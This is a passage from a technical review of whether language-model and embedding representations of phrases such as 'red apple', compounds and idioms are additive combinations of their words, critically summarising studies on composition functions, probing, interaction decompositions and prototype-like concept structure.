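Their last method, the single map for all adjectives, has this additive form. Plain addition is a special case of it (apart from a rescaling of the word vectors), so a well-fitted map should not have done much worse than addition. Its bad result probably reflects how they fitted it, with 2,000 phrases at a time, and is weak evidence about whether phrases are additive. They did not test adding a fixed shift for each adjective to the noun's vector, which would have been the fairest additive comparison for their matrices.

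### Compounds and red balls in modern embeddings

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) applied six composition functions to newer vectors from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search for and compare texts. Their main test set was 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". One function, ridge regression, has the additive form with two matrices and penalizes large coefficients. Another is a small neural network, which could in principle learn interactions between the words.

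| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | Mean of the three | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.773 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.026 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.868 | 0.932 |
| Small neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.932 |

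Plain addition does well for a rule with no fitted parameters, and ridge regression, which is also additive, does better. The neural network did no better than ridge regression with any of the models, but this is weak evidence against an interaction. The network's last hidden layer had only 128 units, far fewer than the 768 to 3,072 entries in the vectors it had to predict. The ridge regression score may also be too high, because Nagar and colleagues specify a split between training and test data only for the neural network, and with OpenAI's vectors the regression had 6,144 inputs for fewer than 9,000 compounds.

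They then paired 25 adjectives (colours, materials, sizes and shapes) with 25 nouns, including odd combinations like "magenta watermelon". Addition reached cosines of 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral and 0.703 for OpenAI. For the colour phrases, they also compared the sum with other ways of describing the same thing. For Google and Mistral, the order of similarity to "red ball", from most to least similar, was roughly:

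1. "red-colored ball"
2. the vector for "red" plus the vector for "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
4. "red" alone and "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

For OpenAI's model, the sum no longer scored clearly higher than the two sentences in third place. Nagar and colleagues take the ranking as a sign that the sum represents "red ball" almost as well as a close paraphrase does. But "ball is red-colored" scored lower than the sum for two of the models, even though it means nearly the same as "red ball", so the cosine probably also depends on whether a text is a phrase or a sentence.

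Nagar and colleagues chose these phrases because their meanings seemed transparent, but some are less simple than "red ball". Seven of the adjectives name materials and nine of the nouns name animals, plants or fruits, so 63 of the 625 phrases are like "wooden cat" and "plastic banana". Partee expects listeners to stretch the noun's meaning in such phrases, as in "stone lion". Nagar and colleagues did not report results for these phrases separately. If the sum fitted them as well as it fitted "wooden chair", that would be more interesting than the average result.

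### High cosines between unrelated phrases

BERT's results show why a high cosine can be misleading. With addition, BERT scored 0.891, higher than any of the modern models. But Nagar and colleagues also measured the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". BERT's vectors for these unrelated compounds were nearly as similar to each other as its predicted vectors were to the correct ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of cosines was 0.289 for BERT with addition and about 0.82 for the modern models.

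Suppose every vector in a model has a large first entry that hardly varies. If "red ball" is (10, 1, 1) and "green door" is (10, −1, −1), their cosine is 98/102, or 0.96, even though the two entries that distinguish them have opposite signs. In real models, a few "rogue" dimensions similarly dominate the cosine between any two tokens, according to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021).

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when this matters. In nine of 19 models, including BERT, a few directions held much of the variance. For these models, comparing the rank order of the entries in two vectors gave a correlation with human labels about 0.05 higher than cosine did. In the other ten, no simple measure was noticeably better than cosine. All but one of the models trained to compare texts were in this second group, so the cosines for the Google,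 Mistral and OpenAI models are probably more meaningful than BERT's, though Parupudi did not test those three.

Random pairs are also an easy baseline to beat. The sum of "red" and "ball" only has to be closer to "red ball" than "bookstore" is to "seashell". A harder test would be whether the sum is closer to "red ball" than to "red cup" or "blue ball", and Baroni and Zamparelli's ranking is more like that test.

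### Unseen combinations across layers and training

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a better baseline in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with the concepts they mention. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels "genre", "theater name" and "location". The sentences contained 90 combinations of concepts, and they averaged the vectors of the sentences with each combination. They then left out one combination at a time, used the others to fit a vector for each concept, and added the vectors of the left-out combination's concepts to predict its average vector. For the baseline, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the labels.

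| Vectors | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Correct combination among the nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 59% |
| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 66% |
| SBERT, last layer | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 training steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 55% |
| BERT, 2 million training steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 48% |

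SBERT is a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. Guo and colleagues conclude that its vectors become more additive through the layers, then abruptly less additive at the last. The cosine does drop there, but the shuffled score drops even more. With the real labels, the cosine is 65% of the way from the shuffled score to a perfect 1 at layer 4 and 56% of the way at the last layer, a modest decline by this measure.

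By the same calculation, most of the change during training happens in the first 20,000 steps. The share is 47% at that point and 49% after 2 million steps, although they report steady improvement over that period.

The untrained network has the highest cosine in the table, 0.988, but this is uninformative because shuffled labels do equally well. However, its predictions put the correct combination among the nearest five 44% of the time, compared with about 4% for shuffled labels with the other models. A likely reason is that sentences about the same concepts share words, and even a network with random weights preserves some information about which words it received. An additive fit can therefore come from shared words, even if the model has learned nothing about how concepts combine.

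Nagar and colleagues combined the parts of real compounds into 10,000 new ones, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". With Mistral's model, addition scored 0.862 for the invented compounds and 0.854 for the real ones, and ridge regression scored 0.925 and 0.914. Invented compounds are thus about as predictable as real ones, which counts against the new-point hypothesis. Nagar and colleagues infer that additivity comes from a model's architecture, not its training data. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that both contribute, because the untrained network already retrieves many combinations, but real labels improve the cosine only after training.

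### A learned map or analogy to similar compounds

Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, compared two ways of predicting the vectors of new compounds. They used about 42,000 Mandarin words and vectors that don't change with context. The first method, CAOSS, learns one pair of matrices for all compounds:

p = W₁u + W₂v

The second, the Compound Analogy Model (CAM), has nothing to fit. To predict the Mandarin word for "bookshop", it looks at other compounds that begin with "book", such as "bookshelf". It subtracts the vector of each compound's second part from the vector of the compound, and averages the results to get a typical shift for "book", d₁. It does the same for compounds that end in "shop" to get d₂. The prediction is

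p = ½[(u + d₁) + (v + d₂)]

Shen and Baayen counted a prediction as correct only if the compound's own vector was the closest of all the candidates. On compounds that neither method had seen, the accuracies were as follows:

| Held-out compounds | CAM | CAOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of all compounds | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Least frequent 10% of all compounds | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Two characters | 0.17 | 0.14 |
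| Three characters | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Four characters | 0.69 | 0.67 |

CAM's lead is much larger on compounds in its training data (0.45 against 0.19 in one comparison), but this is partly circular because a compound's own vector goes into the averages. If neither part occurs in any other compound, the formula returns the vector it is supposed to predict. For a new compound whose parts occur in no other compound, CAM has no shifts to use and averages the two word vectors. About 90% of the parts of the four-character compounds occur in only one compound, so CAM's 0.69 there comes mostly from averaging word vectors.

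Measures from CAM also predicted how quickly people recognised 8,752 two-character words better than measures from CAOSS did. Shen and Baayen conclude that people interpret compounds by local analogy and not by a general rule. For the three hypotheses, however, the two methods are equivalent because both are additive. In CAM, u + d₁ depends only on the first part and v + d₂ only on the second. The methods differ in how they estimate each part's contribution, and neither includes anything specific to the pair.

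### Whether poor fits identify idioms

If the prediction error reflects meaning that the parts don't supply, it should be larger for "gravy train" than for "population growth". Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They first fitted composition functions to 823,000 phrases, using vectors from each model's last layer. In most cases, the best function was an affine map, which multiplies each part's vector by a fitted number and adds a constant. For BERT, the predicted vector for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham" plus the constant. Because unrelated phrases have similar vectors in these models, they also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase.

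Three people then rated how far the meanings of 1,001 phrases follow from their parts. The phrases were idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical structure and similar frequency. The correlation between these ratings and how well the affine map fitted ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, depending on the model and the type of vector. When people had judged one part of a phrase to contribute more to its meaning than the other, the phrase's vector was closer to that part in only 44% to 53% of cases, about what guessing would achieve. For example, RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

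Newer models do somewhat better. Nagar and colleagues compared the cosine between a compound's predicted and actual vectors with people's ratings of how predictable the compound is. The correlation was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's and 0.22 for Mistral's, against −0.11 for BERT. They describe this as consistent with human judgements, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation in the ratings.

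So how well a phrase's vector can be predicted from the vectors of its words doesn't reliably indicate whether the phrase is an idiom or its meaning follows from its parts. The models may not represent idioms differently from other phrases, or they may represent the difference in a small part of the vector that has little effect on the cosine.

### What a small error can hide

Even the better fits leave much of the phrase vector unexplained. A cosine of 0.868 means an angle of about 30 degrees, and about a quarter of the phrase vector's squared length lies outside the predicted direction. For plain addition, with a cosine of 0.772, that share is about 40%. Some of this is probably irrelevant to meaning, but even a much smaller remainder could matter.

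*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs in two ways, by an easy rule and by a hard rule. It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, though the network used both in the same way. A composition function could miss the hard feature completely and still look successful. If a model's vector for "homemade cat" encodes that the cat is probably a toy, that information could be in a similarly low-variance component.

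Fitting methods make this more likely. Ridge regression minimises squared error, and getting the high-variance features right reduces that error most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) makes the same point about networks that learn to reconstruct hidden states.

These vectors also differ from the ones a language model computes with. Embedding models are trained to give similar texts similar vectors, which may itself encourage additivity. Researchers often average a language model's hidden states to get one vector for a text, as Guo and colleagues did for SBERT and Llama, but an average is partly additive by construction. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "red" can't reflect the noun that follows, so one of the two states averaged for a two-token phrase can't contain an interaction. Measuring the interaction term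 in the hidden state at the noun avoids this problem.

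## Probing and decomposing hidden states in language models

The interaction term at the noun depends partly on how information about the modifier gets there, because the route limits how the modifier and noun can combine.

### How the modifier reaches the noun

An attention head adds a weighted mixture of vectors to the noun's hidden state, one for each token so far. The vector it takes from "red" is the same whatever noun follows, so only the weight can depend on the noun. If a head gives "red" a weight of 0.8 at "apple" and 0.4 at "car", "red" shifts both nouns in the same direction, but "car" only half as far. This is an interaction between adjective and noun, and it resembles the one selective modification predicts for a noun whose colour matters less. A model needs several heads, or the small network that follows the attention step, to shift two nouns in different directions.

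Rivière and Trott measured these weights for ambiguous nouns, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They also measured the distance between the noun's hidden states in each pair of sentences and compared it with people's ratings of how related the two uses are. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings. They explained 52% in a model with 410 million parameters and 60% in the best model, which had 6.9 billion, compared with a human benchmark of 64%.

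An attention head that attends to "marinated" might just attend to whatever comes before the noun. To check, Rivière and Trott compared each head's attention to the modifier with its attention to preceding tokens in general. They also inserted filler words between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and tested sentences in which a verb or another noun determines the noun's meaning, as in "He swung the bat".

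The smallest model did poorly on these tests. Its two most promising heads attended to modifiers more than to preceding tokens in general, but only one of them still attended to "friendly" in "friendly sort of lamb". The other, which had attended to the modifier most strongly of all, attended mostly to "of" instead. The heads that attended to verbs were mostly different ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, 11 heads attended to modifiers more than to preceding tokens in general, several still attended to the modifier when filler such as "sort of" followed it, and a few attended to the informative word whether it was a modifier, a verb or a noun.

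Disabling heads gave the opposite pattern. In the smallest model, disabling the two heads removed about a fifth of its match with people's ratings, beyond what was lost by disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the extra loss was only 0.1% of the variation in the ratings, and it disappeared by the final layers. The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many, so other heads probably do the same job.

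These findings all concern ambiguous nouns, so Rivière and Trott leave open whether the same attention heads matter for phrases like "marinated pork", where the noun is unambiguous. They also studied how much a noun draws on its modifier but not what information it draws, so their results don't show whether the model combines the two by addition.

### Word content and phrase meaning in older models

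Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested five models of BERT's generation by comparing the similarity of phrase vectors with people's similarity ratings. The two matched well over 3,345 pairs of phrases. But similar phrases often share words, so they repeated the test on 410 pairs that contain the same two words in reverse order. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" 0.81 for similarity, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.38. Across the 410 pairs, the correlation between vector similarity and people's ratings was often near zero and never reached 0.3.

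A second test had the same outcome. Classifiers trained to recognise paraphrases were very accurate until Yu and Ettinger chose phrases that all shared exactly half their words. Accuracy then fell to about 60% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the vectors contained plenty of information about the words but little about the meaning the phrase adds to them.

This does not establish that the vectors were additive. A sum can distinguish "law school" from "school law" and "house boat" from "boat house". An interaction can also exist without matching people's ratings. Many of the vectors they tested were averages over the phrase's tokens, which obscures word order. The models are also very old now.

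### Probes for what a phrase implies

Dhar and colleagues avoided similarity ratings by testing what follows from a phrase. They used three tasks:

- AddOne adds an adjective to a sentence. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested.
- PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as "red" does from cars to vehicles but "small" does not from elephants to animals.
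- CompComb, which Dhar and colleagues wrote themselves, has 45 sets of three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to choose which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

They gave the tasks to four model families, each with a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger base model. For AddOne and PLANE, they had the model write its choice, separately compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options, and averaged the results.

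| Model | AddOne (F1) | PLANE (F1) | CompComb (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.0 | 33.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.5 | 33.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.4 | 42.7 | 71.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.9 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.6 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.9 | 34.6 | 73.3 |
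| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.6 | 38.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.5 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.6 | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8 | 36.8 | 45.2 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that larger size and instruction tuning don't reliably improve these abilities. I think the AddOne and PLANE scores support a weaker conclusion, because several look like the result of giving the same answer every time. The F1 score averages a model's performance on "yes" and "no" items, weighted by how common each is. On a test with equal numbers of both, a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7 on the "yes" items and 0 on the "no" items, which averages to 33.3. Five models score exactly 33.3 on PLANE.

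Three models score exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which a model could get by always giving the same answer if that answer were correct for about 85% of the items. With that imbalance, random guessing would score about 57. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 scored only 18, so it probably gave mostly the rarer answer or often failed to name an option. The drop from 78 to 18 looks like a change in which answer the model usually gives, and the base model's 78 is not good evidence that it understood adjectives.

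For the internal tests, Dhar and colleagues took hidden states from every fifth layer. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer for AddOne and PLANE. For CompComb, they checked, without any training, whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". All the models beat a random baseline at the layers tested. For AddOne and PLANE, the margin was usually largest in the middle layers. Neither model size nor instruction tuning made much difference.

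They interpret this as a gap between what the models represent and how they behave, but the comparison favours the probes. A probe can learn what counts as a correct answer from PLANE's training set of about 60,000 examples, while the prompted models had to infer it from the question. A random baseline is also easy to beat on AddOne, where always giving the same answer scores 78.

### What a successful probe shows

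A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, because the researcher sets the probe's weights separately from the model's training. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and the second is 1 for phrases like "small elephant" and 0 for phrases like "red car". A probe that reads the second number will be perfectly accurate, but if every later layer multiplies that number by zero, the number has no effect on the model's output. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest editing the hidden states to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

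A probe can also succeed when the model hasn't combined anything. On PLANE, a probe could learn that "red" carries over to broader categories and "small" doesn't, and then check which adjective is present. A plain sum of an adjective vector and a noun vector would be enough for that, so accuracy on this kind of test doesn't measure the size of the interaction term.

### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

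Measuring the interaction term requires a full table of combinations. Here is one coordinate of a made-up hidden state at the noun:

| | apple | car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| green | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The overall mean is 3, the apple effect is 1 and the red effect is 1.5, which add up to a predicted value of 5.5 for "red apple". The actual value is 5, so the interaction is −0.5. It is also −0.5 for "green car" and +0.5 for the other two phrases. The squared effects, summed over the four phrases, are 4 for the nouns, 9 for the adjectives and 1 for the interaction, so the interaction accounts for 1/14 of the variation, or about 7%.

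Houghton and colleagues apply this calculation to every coordinate, but with words in place of nouns and grammatical classes in place of adjectives. They split each coordinate into a mean, an item effect (what "walk" contributes in all its uses), a class effect (what all verbs share) and an interaction (what is specific to "walk" as a verb). One table covers 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and another covers 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each word appears in real sentences at least ten times in each class.

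With so few sentences per cell, the correction for noise matters because squaring makes every error positive. Suppose the true interaction is 0, but chance makes the estimate 0.4 in one half of the sentences and −0.3 in the other. The squares are 0.16 and 0.09, which look like a real effect. Multiplying the two estimates instead gives −0.12, and over many coordinates these products average to zero. When Houghton and colleagues built artificial vectors with an interaction of exactly 10%, this method recovered 10.1%.

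They measured six models. Three are Pythia models, and three are OPT-BabyLM models, which had about a hundredth as much training text. At the last layer, the parts had these shares of the variation in the table:

| | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, OPT-BabyLM | 81–85% | 5–7% | 10–12% |
| Noun or verb, Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 23–24% |
| Subject or object, OPT-BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
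| Subject or object, Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

The interaction was almost absent before the first layer, where the model has not yet used the context. Within each family, it hardly changed with model size. The interaction between word and part of speech was about twice as large in Pythia as in the other family. This would fit the usage-based idea that exposure leads to storing particular combinations, although the two families also differ in other ways.

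These shares also depend on the shape of the table. If every combination had an unrelated random vector, the interaction's expected share would be

(I − 1)(J − 1) / (IJ − 1)

for a table with I rows and J columns. That is 50% for 78 words and two classes, not 100%, because with only two columns a word's average absorbs half of whatever is specific to its cells. Pythia's 24% is therefore nearly half of what the purest version of the new-point hypothesis would give. In a table of 20 adjectives and 20 nouns, the same hypothesis would give 90%.

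However, the table leaves out variation between sentences. Among individual tokens, 56–72% of the variation was specific to the context, and the interaction accounted for only 2–8%.

### What the interaction contains

The item and class effects point in nearly unrelated directions, with less than 1% of the item effect lying along the class direction. But for nouns and verbs, 11% to 24% of the interaction lies within the directions that the item and class effects occupy, about four to ten times as much as expected by chance.

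One would expect some overlap if one factor changes the strength of the other. In the made-up table, going from green to red adds 2 for apples and 4 for cars, so the interaction lies along the same axis as the colour effect. Selective modification predicts that the whole interaction is of this kind, but in these models at least three quarters of it lies along other directions.

Houghton and colleagues also tested whether the interaction contains information about class. They removed each word's average and the direction shared by all verbs, then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, accuracy was 90% and 94%, where guessing gives 50%. When the classes were subject and object, accuracy was 80% and 84%. So part of the difference between the noun and verb uses of a word like "walk" is specific to that word.

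A simpler explanation for the interaction would be that nouns and verbs follow different words, such as "the" and "to", and the hidden state retains some of that context. Houghton and colleagues tested this by predicting the interaction from the preceding token's hidden state, using a linear map fitted on other words. At the last layer, the prediction accounted for only 8–21% of the interaction. Researchers would have to redesign this test for "red apple", where the preceding token is the modifier.

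Some interaction may come from the architecture alone, as it did in the small networks that Houghton and colleagues trained on additive languages. Those networks used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose an adjective and a noun each contribute +1 or −1. The four sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, with no interaction. After ReLU they are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is a third of the variation. This example is extreme, and in the trained networks the interaction was tiny, far smaller than in the language models.

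### The adjective–noun version

The results above are evidence about how models combine two kinds of information, but not about modified concepts as such, because "verb" is not a word in the sentence and does not modify "walk" the way "red" modifies "apple".

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) made the closest adjective–noun measurement in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*. They crossed seven attributes with seven objects and applied the same formula to vectors from ST5-XL, an embedding model that turns a whole text into one vector. The interaction was largest for pairs with strong contextual meanings, as one would expect if it reflects meaning and not just noise. But they examined only the model's final vectors, and nobody seems to have published the layer-by-layer measurement for adjectives and nouns in a language model.

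Anyone who does this will have to choose the adjectives carefully. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), an earlier paper on models that match images with text, calls the additive parts "ideal words" and notes that their meaning is relative to the set of phrases. In the made-up table, the red effect of 1.5 is the effect of "red" as opposed to "green". Adding "fake" would change every noun effect, and probably the interaction's share as well.

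Trager and colleagues also prove a result about the last layer of any language model. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the final hidden state h and a vector v for that word, so that

log [P(white) / P(red)] = h · (v(white) − v(red))

If h is the sum of a mean, an adjective part and a noun part, the right-hand side is also a sum of separate parts. Changing "whole" to "peeled" must then multiply the odds of "white" over "red" by the same factor for every noun. If the odds are 1 to 20 after "The whole apple is" and 10 to 1 after "The peeled apple is", the factor is 200. Odds of 1 to 100 after "The whole tomato is" would then have to become 2 to 1 after "The peeled tomato is", even though peeled tomatoes are still red.

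A model that gets both right must therefore have an interaction in its final hidden state, in the directions that separate "white" from "red". The hidden state at "apple" can be perfectly additive in the middle layers, but the interaction has to exist by the time the model predicts the colour.

Trager and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict a third symbol from two others. Its vectors were roughly additive before training, much as Guo and colleagues found for sentences. Training preserved this additivity when the two symbols affected the third independently and destroyed it when they didn't. Models may therefore start out additive and lose this property where predicting the text requires it.

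### Interactions that follow a rule

A large interaction does not necessarily mean that a model stores a separate point for each combination. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as one about a conference that lasts from January 13 to March 13, "the same time as between May 13 and". The answer, July, depends on the gap between the first two months, which the sentence does not state. The researchers varied all three months and split the last token's hidden state into a separate effect for each month, an interaction for each pair of months, and a three-way interaction.

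The interaction between the first two months depended mostly on the gap between them, so January–March and June–August had similar vectors. From about the 18th of the model's 32 layers, the three-way interaction depended mostly on the answer. A simple rule can predict both interactions. Arora and colleagues found similar patterns in other models and for weekdays, hours and musical notes.

The interactions for the other two pairs of months were just as orderly, at least until the later layers, but removing them barely changed the model's accuracy. Removing the first pair's interaction in the middle layers, or the three-way interaction in later layers, reduced accuracy sharply. Control experiments suggest that the unused interactions can arise just because the months appear together in the sentence. So even an orderly interaction between "red" and "apple" might not affect what the model writes.

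### Idioms

If models store any phrases whole, idioms are the most likely candidates, because the words in an idiom like "a piece of cake" don't suggest its meaning. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examined eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, Gomes compared the hidden states of the last tokens in "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6. For versions of the idiom with one word changed, such as "a slice of cake", it was below about 0.45.

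If each word contributes a fixed vector, swapping "piece" for "slice" should make little difference, because the words mean nearly the same thing. The larger change suggests that "piece" and "cake" interact. Measuring this interaction properly would also require testing the same swap in a phrase that isn't an idiom, such as "a piece of pie".

Gomes then traced which connections produce the figurative meaning by replacing parts of the computation with the corresponding parts from an altered sentence and checking whether the similarity to "easy" changed. Attention between the idiom's words mattered mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last token. One attention head in layer 2 was important for six of the eight idioms.

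That head seems to match the words of particular idioms rather than detect idioms in general. A head sets its attention by comparing a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and attention grows exponentially with their dot product. The product was 72 for the query from "bucket" and the key from "kicked". It averaged 28 when Gomes replaced "kicked" with similar verbs, and it was 50 for "hit", which belongs to "hit the sack". But the match can be loose, since replacing "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail" lowered the average product only to 66. Attention that depends on the particular pair of words helps the model treat "kicked the bucket" differently from "booted the bucket". This head alone, however, would do little to distinguish it from "kicked the pail".

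Models therefore seem to retrieve an idiom's meaning in the same way they pass information from modifiers to nouns, through attention to an earlier word and then further processing at the last token. This may be why cosine fits of phrase vectors fail to distinguish idioms from other phrases, since the figurative meaning changes only part of an idiom's vector and leaves the rest similar to other phrases' vectors.

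There is little evidence on modifier-noun phrases. "Rocket science" was the only one of the eight phrases with that form, and no head changed the phrase's similarity to "difficult" by more than about 0.03, compared with up to 0.20 for "kicked the bucket". Actual rocket science is also difficult, so the model had less literal meaning to override. "Hot dog" or "red herring" would be a better test.

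## Whether models hold concepts as prototype points or as regions

If "red apple" has its own point among a model's vectors, "apple" presumably has one too, which a modifier could move or replace. Researchers can compute a candidate by averaging the vectors for Gala, Fuji and other apples, but any set of vectors has an average, so this is little evidence that the model has a prototype. For the average to work like a human prototype, more typical apples would also have to lie closer to it. Alternatively, a concept could be a region with no special centre, and a modifier would select part of that region.

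### Category boundaries without typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on three sets of human ratings from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. For example, people had rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash.

The researchers first sorted the models' vectors into clusters without using the human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models' input vectors, which don't reflect context, averaged about 0.45, and the best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

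Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. With input vectors, BERT's correlation was 0.38, but most left-to-right models were below 0.15. Correlations were generally even lower in the layers that clustered best. They conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss the prototype structure inside them.

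The second half of that conclusion is less secure, because the name of a category need not lie at its centre. The vector for "bird" helps the model process sentences containing the word "bird", and nothing requires it to equal the average of robins, ostriches and penguins. A weak correlation could mean that the category has no typicality centre, or that the centre is somewhere else. (Researchers have also repeated the test with SAE latents.)

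Shani and colleagues also report that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories. Their score, where lower is better, adds the information needed to pick out an item's cluster to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. But the clustering method, k-means, chooses clusters to make those distances small. People formed their categories without access to the model's vectors, so the comparison favours the clusters.

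### Prototypes that classify objects

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used category averages, which worked well. They gave Llama 3 70B a series of definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defines, and then a new definition ending in an arrow. They took the next-to-last layer's hidden state at the last arrow as the model's representation of the concept. With 24 examples, the model named the right word 89% of the time for a database of everyday objects.

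To classify an object, they averaged the vectors of the other objects in each category and chose the category with the nearest average. They also tried an exemplar rule, which compares the object with every other object individually. These were the accuracies with 48 examples:

| Rule | Newer category set | Older category set |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest average (prototype) | 90.87% | 92.37% |
| Similarity to individual objects (exemplar) | 87.46% | 88.63% |

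The newer set has 23 categories and 962 objects. With 24 examples, choosing the category with the nearest average gave the right answer 90.64% of the time, compared with 77.86% for a popular set of older word vectors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), an earlier study using the same kind of definitions, also found accuracies of around 90% on 18 categories.

These results are compatible with weak typicality. Suppose each bird's vector is a shared "bird" vector plus its own component, and these components have the same length but point in different directions. Every bird is then closer to the average bird than to the average tool, so classification is perfect. But robins and ostriches are equally far from the average bird, so the distance carries no information about typicality.

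Classification was also easier in Xu and colleagues' study for other reasons. They used the human category labels to compute the averages, whereas k-means grouped the items without labels. They removed objects that belong to several categories, while the typicality datasets deliberately include doubtful cases. Their vectors came from full definitions, which are less ambiguous than single words.

High accuracy with averages doesn't show that the model itself uses them, since the researchers computed them. The exemplar rule was only three to four percentage points behind, although it relies almost entirely on an object's nearest neighbours. (It weights each neighbour by e^(−100 × distance), so one that is closer by 0.01 counts 2.7 times as much.)

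Other results suggest that models do encode how members of a category differ, but along particular directions. To rank animals by size, Xu and colleagues drew a line from the vector for "ant" to the vector for "whale" and measured how far along it each animal fell. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. A model could therefore encode much of what makes a robin a typical bird, such as its size, without placing "robin" near the centre of the bird vectors.

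When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the model's vectors predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and because people don't always agree with each other, the most the model could be expected to predict is about 68%. Its errors were most frequent when the choice depended on colour. People were looking at pictures, which puts a language model at a disadvantage. Still, "red apple" may be a poor standard example for comparing models with people, because colour is the kind of property on which models and people agree least.

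The definitions are also phrases, so this experiment comes closer to modified concepts than most work on categories. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead the model to "moon". Shuffling all the words in the definitions reduced accuracy from 89% to 78%, so the model could identify most concepts from an unordered list of words. This result doesn't distinguish a plain sum from the many functions with large interactions between words that also ignore word order.

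### Kinds of fir and kinds of dresser

Modified nouns usually name narrower categories than "bird" or "tool". Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied these narrower categories by asking 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, drinking glasses and firs. Many of the answers were modified nouns, like *bicchiere di vetro* (a glass tumbler). The researchers gave the same task to eight models, two of which also process images.

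The answers the models produced most readily seldom matched people's. The best model, Mistral's NeMo, gave the same top answer as people for 25% of the nouns, and its top five answers overlapped with theirs by 24%.

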